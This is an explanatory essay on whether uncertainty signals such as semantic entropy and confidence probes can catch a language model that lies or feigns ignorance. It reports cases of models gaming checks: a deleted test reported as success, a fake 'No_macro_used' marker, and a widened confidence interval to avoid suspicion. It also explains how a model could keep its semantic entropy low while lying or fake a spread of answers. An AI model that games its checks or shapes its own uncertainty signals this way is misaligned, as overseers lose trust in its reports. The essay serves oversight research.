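# Whether language model uncertainty signals would survive a strategically deceptive model

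## Honest errors, lies and the assumption behind uncertainty signals

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it assigns a probability to every token (a piece of text, often three or four characters long) that could come next, picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because of this randomness, the same question can produce different answers on different runs, so it makes sense to treat a model as a source of sampled answers and ask how much they vary.

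Models often state falsehoods as fluently as facts, which researchers call hallucination. Uncertainty quantification tries to detect it by estimating how unsure the model is. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the usual procedure, which is to compute an uncertainty score for an answer and flag the answer if the score exceeds a set threshold. Much of the appeal is that nobody has to look the answer up or consult a second model. The procedure assumes that a model lacking knowledge will still produce something plausible, and that its uncertainty will show up in the score. Researchers developed these methods for models that make mistakes, not for models that know the right answer and hide it.

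### Three signals and two ways to score them

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when a researcher asks it the same question several times. Stated confidence is the model's report of how sure it is, given as a probability or a phrase. A confidence probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations (the numbers its network computes as it runs) to predict whether the model is unsure or wrong. Token probabilities are the probabilities the model assigned to the pieces of text it produced. Some versions of semantic entropy use them, and they are also a signal on their own.

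Such a signal can be judged by two measures. The first is calibration, which is how closely confidence matches the frequency of right answers. A model that attaches 80% confidence to fifty answers is calibrated at that level if forty of them are right and overconfident if only twenty-five are. The second is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the signal ranks a random bad case as more suspect than a random good one. Suppose a model gives two right answers with confidence 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones with confidence 0.7 and 0.3. In three of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the wrong answer has the lower confidence, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect signal would score 1.

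Calibration does not guarantee that a model's confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) give the example of a model that attaches 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong answers get the same score. For realistic factual questions, they find published AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulate a model that errs on 25% of questions and whose signal has an AUROC of 0.71. Using that signal to cut the error rate to 5% discards 52% of the correct answers. An AUROC of 0.85 still means discarding about 28%. These signals are therefore only moderately good at filtering out even honest mistakes.

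### Four kinds of false answer

Semantic entropy, the best-known of the methods, was designed to detect one kind of false answer. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues divide false answers by cause and target confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, even with identical instructions. They distinguish confabulations from consistent errors that a model picks up from bad training data, such as common misconceptions; from cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward; and from systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. All of these look alike to a user, but the researchers argue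 that grouping them together as hallucinations is unhelpful because their mechanisms differ.

Confabulation has a fairly mundane explanation, which doesn't require the model to have a plan or to hold back anything it knows. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open-source model for the lead author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, their analysis predicts that a model will get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong after its first stage of training. Later training tends to preserve the habit of guessing, since most tests give one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know". Even a guess with one chance in 365 of being right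 has a better expected score than "I don't know".

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this limit themselves. They write in their discussion that the method does not directly address models that are confidently wrong because their training led them into systematic reasoning errors or into "systematically misleading the user". *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post for general readers by their Oxford research group, OATML, includes "deliberate" deception by a model among the things the method won't catch (the quotation marks are the group's own). According to the post, a low score lets the user be moderately confident of having ruled out a "careless error".

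The exclusion matters more if the other kinds of error are common. Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790 at detecting wrong answers of any kind, against roughly 0.69 to 0.70 for the alternatives. Farquhar and colleagues took this as a sign that confabulations made up a large share of the errors. They gave LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models questions from trivia, biology and school arithmetic, with a plain instruction to answer, and nothing in the set-up gave the models a reason to deceive. The 0.790 therefore measures how well semantic entropy detects mistakes, and testing whether it also detects lies would require a test set that contains them.

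Newer work suggests that it is mainly arbitrary errors that become rarer as models improve. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and fifteen further samples all give the same wrong meaning. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, errors that varied between samples fell sharply with size, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. Semantic entropy scored an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones, which is about as good as guessing or worse. This drop nearly follows from the definition, since semantic entropy measures disagreement between samples. The results for probes are more informative, because probes don't depend on such disagreement. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of question scored 0.86 to 0.96 on the varying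 errors and 0.75 to 0.86 on the self-consistent ones.

The same weakness appears on *TruthfulQA*, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy reaches an AUROC of only 0.58 there because models learn the same misconceptions and state them confidently. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) argues that entropy signals in general measure how confidently a model generates text, whether or not the text is true. A model that reliably answers "I don't know" produces the same low entropy as one that reliably states a fact.

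### What makes a falsehood a lie

A misconception and a lie can be the same false sentence, repeated equally consistently, but they differ in whether the speaker believes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that the other person believe it to be true. By this definition, someone who sincerely repeats a falsehood is not lying, and a lie can turn out to be true. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is elsewhere, but the interrogators find the comrade there.

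Applying this to a machine is awkward, and researchers have done it in different ways. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021), which the *Nature* paper cites for its category of lies, calls an AI system truthful if what it states is true, undeluded if what it believes is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. In these terms, a misconception is a failure to be undeluded, and an ordinary lie is a failure of honesty. But Evans and colleagues thought it unclear whether the systems of the time had beliefs, so they defined an AI lie without reference to belief, as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. By that definition, an AI sales assistant whose training rewarded only purchases could lie without knowing the truth.

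Lies are a problem for uncertainty signals because the model hides what it knows, so a definition of lying has to include that knowledge. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses the term "knowing falsehood" for a statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. Similarly, a lie here means a statement that a language model makes while internally representing it as false. Strategic deception is a separate concept that also requires intent.

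*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows how one might test what a model believes. The researchers put a model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as writing publicity for a client. They then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no matter. They count a lie if the neutral answers agree with one another and contradict the statement made under pressure. Ten prominent models of early 2025, since superseded, lied in 27% to 63% of the examples. Models trained with more computing power knew more facts but were, if anything, less honest. Greater knowledge therefore removes some of the errors that uncertainty signals catch, but it does not remove the lies.

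A model that contradicts what it knows may not be lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a model under such a prompt may be playing a role it thinks the user wants. They add that some prompts seem to change what the model believes, in which case its false statement is sincere. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, studied errors in ordinary question answering. They selected questions that three small models repeatedly answered correctly, then reworded the prompts without trying to manipulate the models. Of the wrong answers that resulted, between 9% and 43% came with high certainty. The models knew the correct answers in the sense that they could give them under a different wording, but nothing shows that they represented the wrong answers as false while giving them. They may have failed to retrieve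 the facts, which would make these honest errors.

### The assumption in two steps

Anyone who trusts an answer because its uncertainty score is low assumes that the model is wrong more often when it is internally unsure, and that the score tracks this internal uncertainty. Both assumptions depend on a third, the non-adversarial assumption, which is that a model does not shape its uncertainty signals to mislead the person measuring them. Yona and colleagues make a similar distinction between matching the outside world and matching the model's internal state. They consider matching the internal state easier, since the system already contains everything it requires. They describe the errors that remain when a confident model is wrong as "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge can fix.

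When a model lies, its uncertainty no longer indicates whether its answer is false. Suppose a model knows that a drug trial failed but tells an investor that it succeeded. The model is sure about the trial's result, so even a perfect measurement of its uncertainty, with no tampering, would be low, and the false answer would not be flagged.

It might help to measure the model's estimate that its own sentence is true, rather than its uncertainty about whether the trial failed. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between reported belief, the model's answer when asked how likely its claim is to be true, and commitment, its answer when asked how firmly it could defend the claim if challenged. The two usually match for a sincere speaker, but a liar can defend a claim firmly while giving it almost no chance of being true. An accurate report of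 belief would then expose the lie, even though the model has no doubt about the facts.

That route works only while the signal tracks the model's internal state, which a shaped signal no longer does. When asked, the model that lied about the trial can also claim a 95% chance that its statement is true. A model that is unsure but presents its guess as certain also gives a misleading signal, even if the guess is right. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes feigned confidence and concealed doubt in its classification of deceptive outputs. A model that is sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability, can instead profess doubt about something it knows.

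Honest models also fail on both steps, to a degree. The self-consistent errors show that a model can be wrong without being uncertain, and Yona and colleagues cite evidence that the later stages of training leave models sounding more confident than the variation in their answers justifies. A researcher can measure an ordinary gap of this kind on questions with known answers and then correct for it. The correction carries over to new questions as long as the model behaves on them as it did in the test, which the researcher can't assume if the model adapts to the person measuring it.

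### Reflex and strategy

Some models produce falsehoods without adapting in this way. Shi and colleagues imagine a model that tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement as a treatment for anxiety. The model may lack the facts and produce a plausible sentence. It may have seen mixed evidence and agree with the user because its training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an aim that the user's false belief would serve, such as keeping the user engaged. The sentence is the same in each case. To call it strategic deception, they ask for evidence that the model has an objective, represents that misleading this recipient would advance it, and chooses its output on that basis.

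Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from the study of animals. A stick insect misleads predators simply by its shape. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, which is an instinctive response to circumstances. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will come to believe, and would act differently against a different opponent. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden, falls between the opossum and the poker player. It may have some idea of what its owner thinks, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. If it carries on exactly as before when its owner is plainly sceptical, a learned habit is the more likely explanation.

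Their example from machine learning is a model that researchers fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. It deceives Alice in a sense, but it probably does not aim to make her believe anything. Researchers can again test this by changing the circumstances and checking whether the falsehoods change with them. Strategic deception, by contrast, is misleading someone to achieve a goal, in a way adapted to what that person can observe.

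A trained reflex and strategic deception affect uncertainty signals differently. With a reflex like the Alice model's, uncertainty no longer reliably indicates error, because the model can consistently give a wrong answer even where it has the right one. Training targeted the answer and put no pressure on the model's estimate of whether that answer is true, so measuring that estimate might still expose the falsehood. A strategic deceiver that knows about the measurement has a reason to interfere with it, because a falsehood that gets flagged does not serve its goal.

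Training can blur this difference. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained by reinforcement learning to summarise loan applications in a deliberately biased setting. The model was rewarded for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any open mention of nationality. The model came to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, and the monitor did not detect this. Because the task was so narrow, they think the model more likely learned a reflex than reasoned about the monitor. If so, a model's output can get past a check without the model reasoning about the check, because training rewarded whatever got past it.

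## What a model would need in order to shape its own uncertainty signals

An uncertainty signal can become misleading in three ways. The model can choose to mislead while it is answering, training can leave it with a habit that distorts the signal without any plan to do so, or training can reward the misleading signal directly. Only the first requires situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in.

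### Habits, rewards and choices

A habit is a side effect of training for something else. If human raters prefer answers that sound sure, a model trained on their ratings learns to use a confident tone for guesses as well as facts. To learn this habit, it doesn't need to know that it is a language model or that anyone will treat its tone as a measurement.

The reward can also depend on the signal, much as the loan-summarising model's reward depended on a monitor. If a developer penalises every answer that an uncertainty detector flags, the model can avoid the penalty by making fewer mistakes or by making mistakes that the detector misses. It doesn't need to be aware of the detector to do either. Training against the signal in this way may do more damage than a habit of overconfidence. A researcher can correct for a constant excess of confidence, but no correction can separate right answers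 from wrong ones if both have come to receive the same score.

A model that chooses to mislead represents the possibility that someone is measuring it and changes its answers because of it. Tests on questions with known answers would expose a stable habit of giving misleading answers or a detector that training had ruined, but they could miss a model that behaves well only during the test.

One route can also lead to another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes an example from training. The task forbade macros, but the model used them and put an unused variable called "No_macro_used", set to true, at the top of its script. Anthropic's researchers examined the episode with an activation verbalizer, a tool that turns a model's internal activations into short plain-language descriptions. The descriptions included the phrase "trick to obscure intent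 from code-checking heuristics", while the model's written reasoning did not mention a checker. If an automatic checker had accepted the marker and rewarded the script, training would have strengthened the trick, and the model might later have repeated it out of habit. The researchers did not test whether the hidden reasoning caused the behaviour. The marker was a false sign of obedience rather than confidence, so the case is only an analogy for uncertainty signals.

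To mislead deliberately, a model has to recognise that someone may be measuring it, know how uncertain it is, be able to alter the signal, and have a reason to do so. How much of each it needs depends on the signal and the lie.

### Recognising a possible measurement

Most of the evidence on recognition concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test. Anthropic looked for it in the automated audits of Mythos Preview, in which another AI system puts the model through invented scenarios and looks for bad behaviour. The researchers removed the conversations that openly mentioned testing or monitoring. For each of the model's remaining turns, a grader then read the text for any mention of a test, and the activation verbalizer described the model's internal state just before it began to reply.

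Anthropic found some form of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of turns, and in most of these the model did not mention it. Another 9.4% were ambiguous, and 83.0% showed no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asked the model, acting as a shopping assistant on an illegal marketplace, to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and wrote about the dangers of nuclear proliferation, but the verbalizer described a safety evaluation with an increasingly manipulative user. A reader who saw only the reply would have concluded that the model took the request at face value.

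For comparison, the researchers examined about 2,700 turns from Anthropic's internal use of the model for programming. Seven (roughly 0.3%) showed hidden awareness, and none mentioned a test. This suggests that the model can often tell tests from real work, but the audits also contain many threatened shutdowns and discoveries of wrongdoing, which rarely come up in ordinary programming. Anthropic acknowledges that false suspicion could be more common in real situations with higher stakes. The verbalizer's results are also uncertain, since a probe that the researchers built to detect the same awareness agreed with them only weakly, though the probe itself was noisy.

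Later models appear to suspect tests more often. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs. The gap between this figure and Anthropic's 7.6% doesn't measure growth, because AISI counted whole runs of a single test, each of which gave the model many chances to raise the question, while Anthropic counted single turns across many scenarios. Even for Mythos Preview, a majority of complete audit transcripts contained some hidden awareness of being tested, although conversations that openly discussed the evaluation afterwards may account for part of that.

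Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2 give a fairer comparison between models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, examines them in detail. A judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10, using evidence from the audited model's internals. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected something it did. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The rise is steady but much smaller than a jump from 7.6% to 96%.

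A model can also be mistaken about being in a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A model's statements about being in a test may therefore be errors or excuses.

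A model may suspect that it is being tested without suspecting that its uncertainty is being measured, and some measurements are easier to notice than others. When a prompt asks for stated confidence, the model can see the request. Semantic entropy is computed from several runs, but nothing in any one run reveals the others, and a confidence probe adds no text to the conversation. To suspect either of these two measurements, the model would have to rely on a hint in the prompt or on what it had learned in training about how researchers work. However, a model that treated every conversation as possibly measured would not need to detect any particular measurement.

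There is some evidence that models adjust what an observer can see. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), an account of AISI's findings on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. It also reports an OpenAI test in which agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once the researchers told them that a monitor was watching. This shows that knowledge of an observer can change the material available to the observer, although writing less is not the same as lying.

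### Knowing one's own uncertainty

A model that wants to hide its doubt must have some access to it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use an internal sense of confidence to decide whether to answer. The four-phase experiment gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B a thousand difficult factual questions with four options each.

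In the first phase, the models had to choose one of four options. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, after correcting it for calibration on a separate thousand questions. They also separately showed each model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In the second phase, they asked the same questions but added a fifth option to decline to answer. They warned the models that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

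They then modelled the chance of abstaining as σ(β₀ + β_C × confidence + β_D × difficulty), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Confidence is the figure from the first phase, before the model could abstain. Difficulty is an outside measure based on how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly in twenty runs. The formula implies a threshold, the level of confidence at which a model is as likely to abstain as to answer. With invented values of 4 for β₀ and −10 for β_C, and ignoring difficulty, the threshold is 0.4. A model with confidence 0.6 would abstain about 12% of the time, and one with confidence 0.2 about 88% of the time.

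Confidence predicted abstention, with an effect about ten times as large as those of rival explanations, such as the topic of the question or how easily a search could find relevant facts. This was only a correlation, so in the third phase Kumaran and colleagues intervened on Gemma's activations. They took 25 questions that the model had answered correctly with high confidence (0.64 on average) and 25 that it had answered correctly with low confidence (0.29). They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a direction, which they added or subtracted while the model worked through 500 questions. Pushing the activations towards high confidence made Gemma abstain less often, and pushing them towards low confidence made it abstain more often.

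The result is somewhat less striking than it sounds, because the direction the researchers extracted probably contains some plain inclination to abstain. They had sorted the questions by the gap between Gemma's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining. In a further statistical analysis, they found that the intervention worked mainly by shifting confidence between the options, not by changing the rule that turns confidence into a decision, but abstaining was itself one of those options. In the fourth phase, they told the models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold, and the models adjusted their abstentions as the threshold changed.

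Stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models, even after controlling for answer probabilities, though it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Activations just before the answer contained more information about confidence than either measure. These models therefore have something like a sense of their own uncertainty, which affects what they do and which they can partly put into words. Kumaran and colleagues studied models that had no reason to mislead anyone, and abstaining is an honest use of that sense. To conceal doubt, a model would have to use the same information for a different decision, and their experiments do not test whether a model can do this.

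Other internal information does not seem to reach a model's reports at all. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered part of the computation inside eight open models from seven families and asked them whether anything had changed. Control runs had no alteration, so a model that always reported a change would score no better than chance. None of the eight did better than chance, and the AUROC over 11,216 paired trials was 0.5007.

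Information about the alteration was available in the same activations, where a simple probe detected it with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. A model specially trained for the task correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones. Qwen2.5-7B, which lacked this training, gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but it was less confident in that answer when Ferrara had altered its computation. This difference in confidence separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

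Noticing an artificial change to one's computation is a different task from knowing whether one is sure of a fact. Ferrara's models were also small, at 0.5 to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and he leaves the question open for larger ones. His results are evidence against a general ability to inspect one's own workings, which makes it less likely that a small model could deliberately control a signal deep in its activations. But the trained model shows that this limit can disappear quickly if a developer teaches the skill, perhaps to make models more transparent.

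A model can tell many lies with very little self-knowledge. To tell an investor that a failed drug trial succeeded, it only has to know how the trial ended and state the opposite confidently. Imitating an honest level of doubt is harder, because the model has to know how unsure it would normally seem on that kind of question.

### Altering the signal and having a reason to

Of the requirements, the ability to alter a signal varies most between signals. A model can change its stated confidence by writing a different number. To control semantic entropy, it would have to control how much its answers vary in meaning across separate runs, without seeing the other runs. To mislead a probe, it would have to change its activations. According to 凤凰网's account of the AISI tests, recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when a researcher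 instructs them to, but they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. These tests involve control over text under instruction, so they give little evidence about control over the other signals.

A small, short-term goal, such as getting one piece of work accepted, can be reason enough for a model to mislead. In another training task from the Mythos Preview card, the instructions tied most of the model's reward to making five failing tests pass and prohibited modifying any test files. The model's fix broke a different test, and it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. For about a tenth of the text, the verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader, including a worry about a penalty for deleting tests. The same card describes the model accidentally seeing an answer and then widening a confidence interval to avoid suspicion, so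 all four requirements have already been met at least once for stated confidence.

However, a model's suspicion that it is being tested does not show that it intends to deceive. A model can think it is in an evaluation and refuse to buy uranium because buying uranium is dangerous. To find out how much this suspicion matters, Anthropic subtracted directions associated with tests and monitoring from the activations of an early version of Mythos Preview and repeated the audits. The model mentioned tests less and behaved moderately worse, mostly by cooperating more with users who wanted to misuse it. Deception barely increased, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Some of the model's good behaviour therefore depended on its suspicion, but there is little sign that the suspicion was suppressing a tendency to deceive. The subtraction had to be mild to keep the model's output coherent,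 so the model may still have had some awareness of being tested.

In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that a model behaves better when it suspects a test. OpenAI's experiments suggest that what a model thinks the test is for may help explain the gap. For instance, a model might decide that a warning is part of a puzzle it is supposed to get past. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic also found that the model's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this awareness had so far had "only modest behavioral effects".

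It is unknown how much suspecting a test changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that the model's frequent suspicion makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. cheema objects that the company published almost nothing on whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. In the 43% of transcripts where awareness shaped a choice, the model could have been more careful, more reckless or more evasive. None of these figures measures how often a model has a reason to misstate its uncertainty. A model could have such a reason without suspecting a test, for example when it is trying to get a user to accept its work.

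## Semantic entropy when the model chooses its answers

Because of how semantic entropy is calculated, the difficulty of manipulating it depends on whether the goal is to make the model look sure or unsure. Manipulation looks hard because the measure compares several runs of a model, and no run has access to the others.

### From ten answers to one score

Farquhar and colleagues ask a model the same question ten times, changing only the random seed between runs. They sample at temperature 1, so the program draws tokens roughly in proportion to the probabilities the model gives them. They also draw one answer at a temperature of 0.1, which favours the most likely tokens more strongly. They treat this answer as the model's best attempt and mark it right or wrong.

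Next, they sort the ten answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer to a question about France's capital. A second language model, GPT-3.5, judges entailment. Each new answer joins a group whose meaning it matches or starts a new one. GPT-3.5 can be too strict about what counts as the same meaning. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. GPT-3.5 treated these as different meanings, so Llama 2 got a high uncertainty score even though it could answer the question correctly.

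The last step turns the groups into a number. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which the researchers adjust for length because long answers would otherwise look improbable. They add up the probabilities of the answers in each group c and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1. This gives p(c), the probability that the model expresses that meaning. Semantic entropy is then

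SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where the sum runs over all the groups. The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. If a provider does not reveal token probabilities, p(c) can simply be the share of the samples that fall into the group, and this counting version performed about as well. With ten samples, the score runs from 0, when all ten agree, to ln 10, or about 2.30, when no two do.

Semantic entropy performed well by 2024 standards, with an average AUROC of 0.790 across six models and five sets of questions. The score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. It outperformed ordinary entropy, which treats every new wording as a new answer; a classifier trained on the model's activations; and P(True), which shows the model its own answer and measures the probability it gives to the word "true". P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and the researchers thought it might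 become competitive for "very capable honest models". The honesty qualification applies to semantic entropy too, since the researchers exclude misleading models from what it can detect.

### The liar comes out on top

Suppose four models each answer the same question ten times. The first is honest and guessing, and its answers fall into groups of four, three, two and one. The second is honest and knows the answer, but gets it wrong once. The third knows the answer and repeats one lie. The fourth knows the answer but pretends not to, and divides its replies evenly among five answers.

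| Model | Size of each group of answers | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, guessing | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 |
| Honest, knows the answer | 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| Repeats one lie | 10 | 0 |
| Feigns ignorance | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.61 |

For the guesser, the four groups contribute 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to 1.28. The liar has a single group with p = 1, and since ln 1 is 0, its score is 0. By this measure, the liar is the most reliable of the four models, ahead of the honest model that knows the answer.

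Moving the threshold does not help. Any threshold that accepts the honest model at 0.33 also accepts the liar at 0, as does any threshold that accepts an honest model with ten matching answers. The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, not the content of the answers. Semantic entropy can catch a lie that the model tells only some of the time. If the liar told the lie six times and the truth four times, it would score 0.67, and a strict threshold would flag it.

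The model that feigns ignorance looks even less certain than the real guesser, because a guesser usually favours one answer. A system that filters out answers with high semantic entropy would withhold a good answer from this fourth model, but pass on a false one from the third, which appears certain.

### Holding one answer and faking a spread

A model can repeat the same lie across runs without coordinating them. Every run starts from the same prompt and the same trained network, so whatever makes a particular falsehood likely in one run makes it likely in the others. The goal also often determines what the lie must be. A model trying to gain an investor's confidence in a failed drug trial has to claim that the trial succeeded, and a yes-or-no question has only one false answer.

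Lies without a goal are less predictable. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, instructed three models to play a liar on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. Google's Gemma sometimes wrote that it would pick a wrong option arbitrarily, and in one case it settled on one and then switched to another. Ten such runs could give different answers, and semantic entropy would then flag the question. But this liar has no reason to prefer one false belief over another, so it is a poor stand-in for a strategically deceptive model.

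Language models tend to repeat the same answer even when they are free to choose. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model asked 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100 answered 42 in 78% of the calls. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of them. Asked to flip a coin, it answered heads 85% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.42 nats, compared with 0.69 for a fair coin. Models from five other families also gave certain numbers disproportionately often, though not always the same ones.

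This habit helps a model that repeats a lie but hinders one that feigns ignorance. To feign ignorance believably, a model has to vary its answers across runs in roughly the proportions of a real guesser. It can't see its answers from other runs, so each run would have to choose at random with suitable odds. According to *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026), models can describe a distribution accurately and still fail to sample from it. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) draws the same conclusion from earlier studies.

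In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) measured how large this failure is and how much changing the prompt can reduce it. They gave five models a list of options with a probability for each, called each model 100 times, and repeated this ten times. They compared the resulting frequencies with the target using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ, and reported it in thousandths. Because 100 draws rarely match a target exactly, even a proper random-number generator usually scores slightly above 0.

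In one task, the models had to answer "heads" 30% of the time and "tails" 70% of the time. The random-number generator scored 1.9. GPT-4o scored 117.28 in all ten repetitions, which is exactly the score a model would get by answering "tails" every time. The requested distribution has an entropy of 0.61 nats, but GPT-4o's answers had an entropy of 0. If a model tried to feign doubt this way, its semantic entropy would indicate complete certainty.

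The remedy is to prompt the model to write a random string first and derive its choice from it. With this prompt, GPT-4o's score fell to 9.6, and two models that reason at length before answering, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, scored 2.5 and 1.5, about as well as the random-number generator. On a harder task with nine options, one of them much likelier than the rest, QwQ-32B's score fell from 261 to 11 and DeepSeek-R1's from 138 to 18, while the generator scored 14. Misaki and Akiba also derive an upper bound on the error. One part of the bound shrinks as the string gets longer, and the other depends only on the number of samples. Longer reasoning also made a model's random numbers more uniform.

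They also tested the method against opponents that look for patterns, a situation closer to that of a model being measured. DeepSeek-R1 played rock-paper-scissors against ten strong programs, in matches of 100 rounds. Only the programs could see the history of play. When the prompt only told the model to choose at random, the programs found its biases and it scored worse. With the string, it roughly broke even, which is the best a random player can expect.

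Models from 2025 could therefore control the spread of their answers across separate runs when told how, although models below about 8 billion parameters often fail to carry out the procedure. Feigning ignorance would be harder, because Misaki and Akiba supplied both the options and the odds. A deceptive model would have to think of plausible wrong answers itself and estimate how an ignorant model would divide its guesses among them. It would also have to adopt such a procedure without being prompted, and a reader might notice if it did so in its written reasoning.

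In experiments so far, small models have feigned ignorance badly. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) adapts a method psychologists use to detect faked memory loss. Someone who knows nothing gets some multiple-choice questions right by luck, so a score well below chance shows that the person recognises the right answers and avoids them. Small models told to underperform were cruder, favouring certain answer positions regardless of content. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes the same behaviour in Llama-3-8B, whose honest answers were spread almost evenly across the positions. The paper acknowledges that a sufficiently sophisticated model could imitate both the accuracy and the spread of an honest one. Semantic entropy faces a similar difficulty, although it measures variation in repeated answers to one question rather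 than the spread of answers across different questions.

Where the test allows it, a sandbagging model can also take the easier option of saying "I don't know" every time, which gives a semantic entropy of 0. The difficulty of faking a spread of answers therefore protects an evaluator only when the model has to commit to an answer.

### Confident mistakes as a stand-in for lies

Honest errors can partly test the claim that semantic entropy misses stable falsehoods, because a misconception repeated ten times gets the same score as a lie repeated ten times. *TruthfulQA*, whose questions invite common misconceptions, is the usual benchmark for this. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that, across four models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.60 on *TruthfulQA*, while probes that read the model's activations had 0.80 to 0.94. For Qwen2-7B, semantic entropy scored 0.58 and the probe scored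 0.94. Entropy computed from token probabilities scored 0.51 to 0.52, which is close to guessing.

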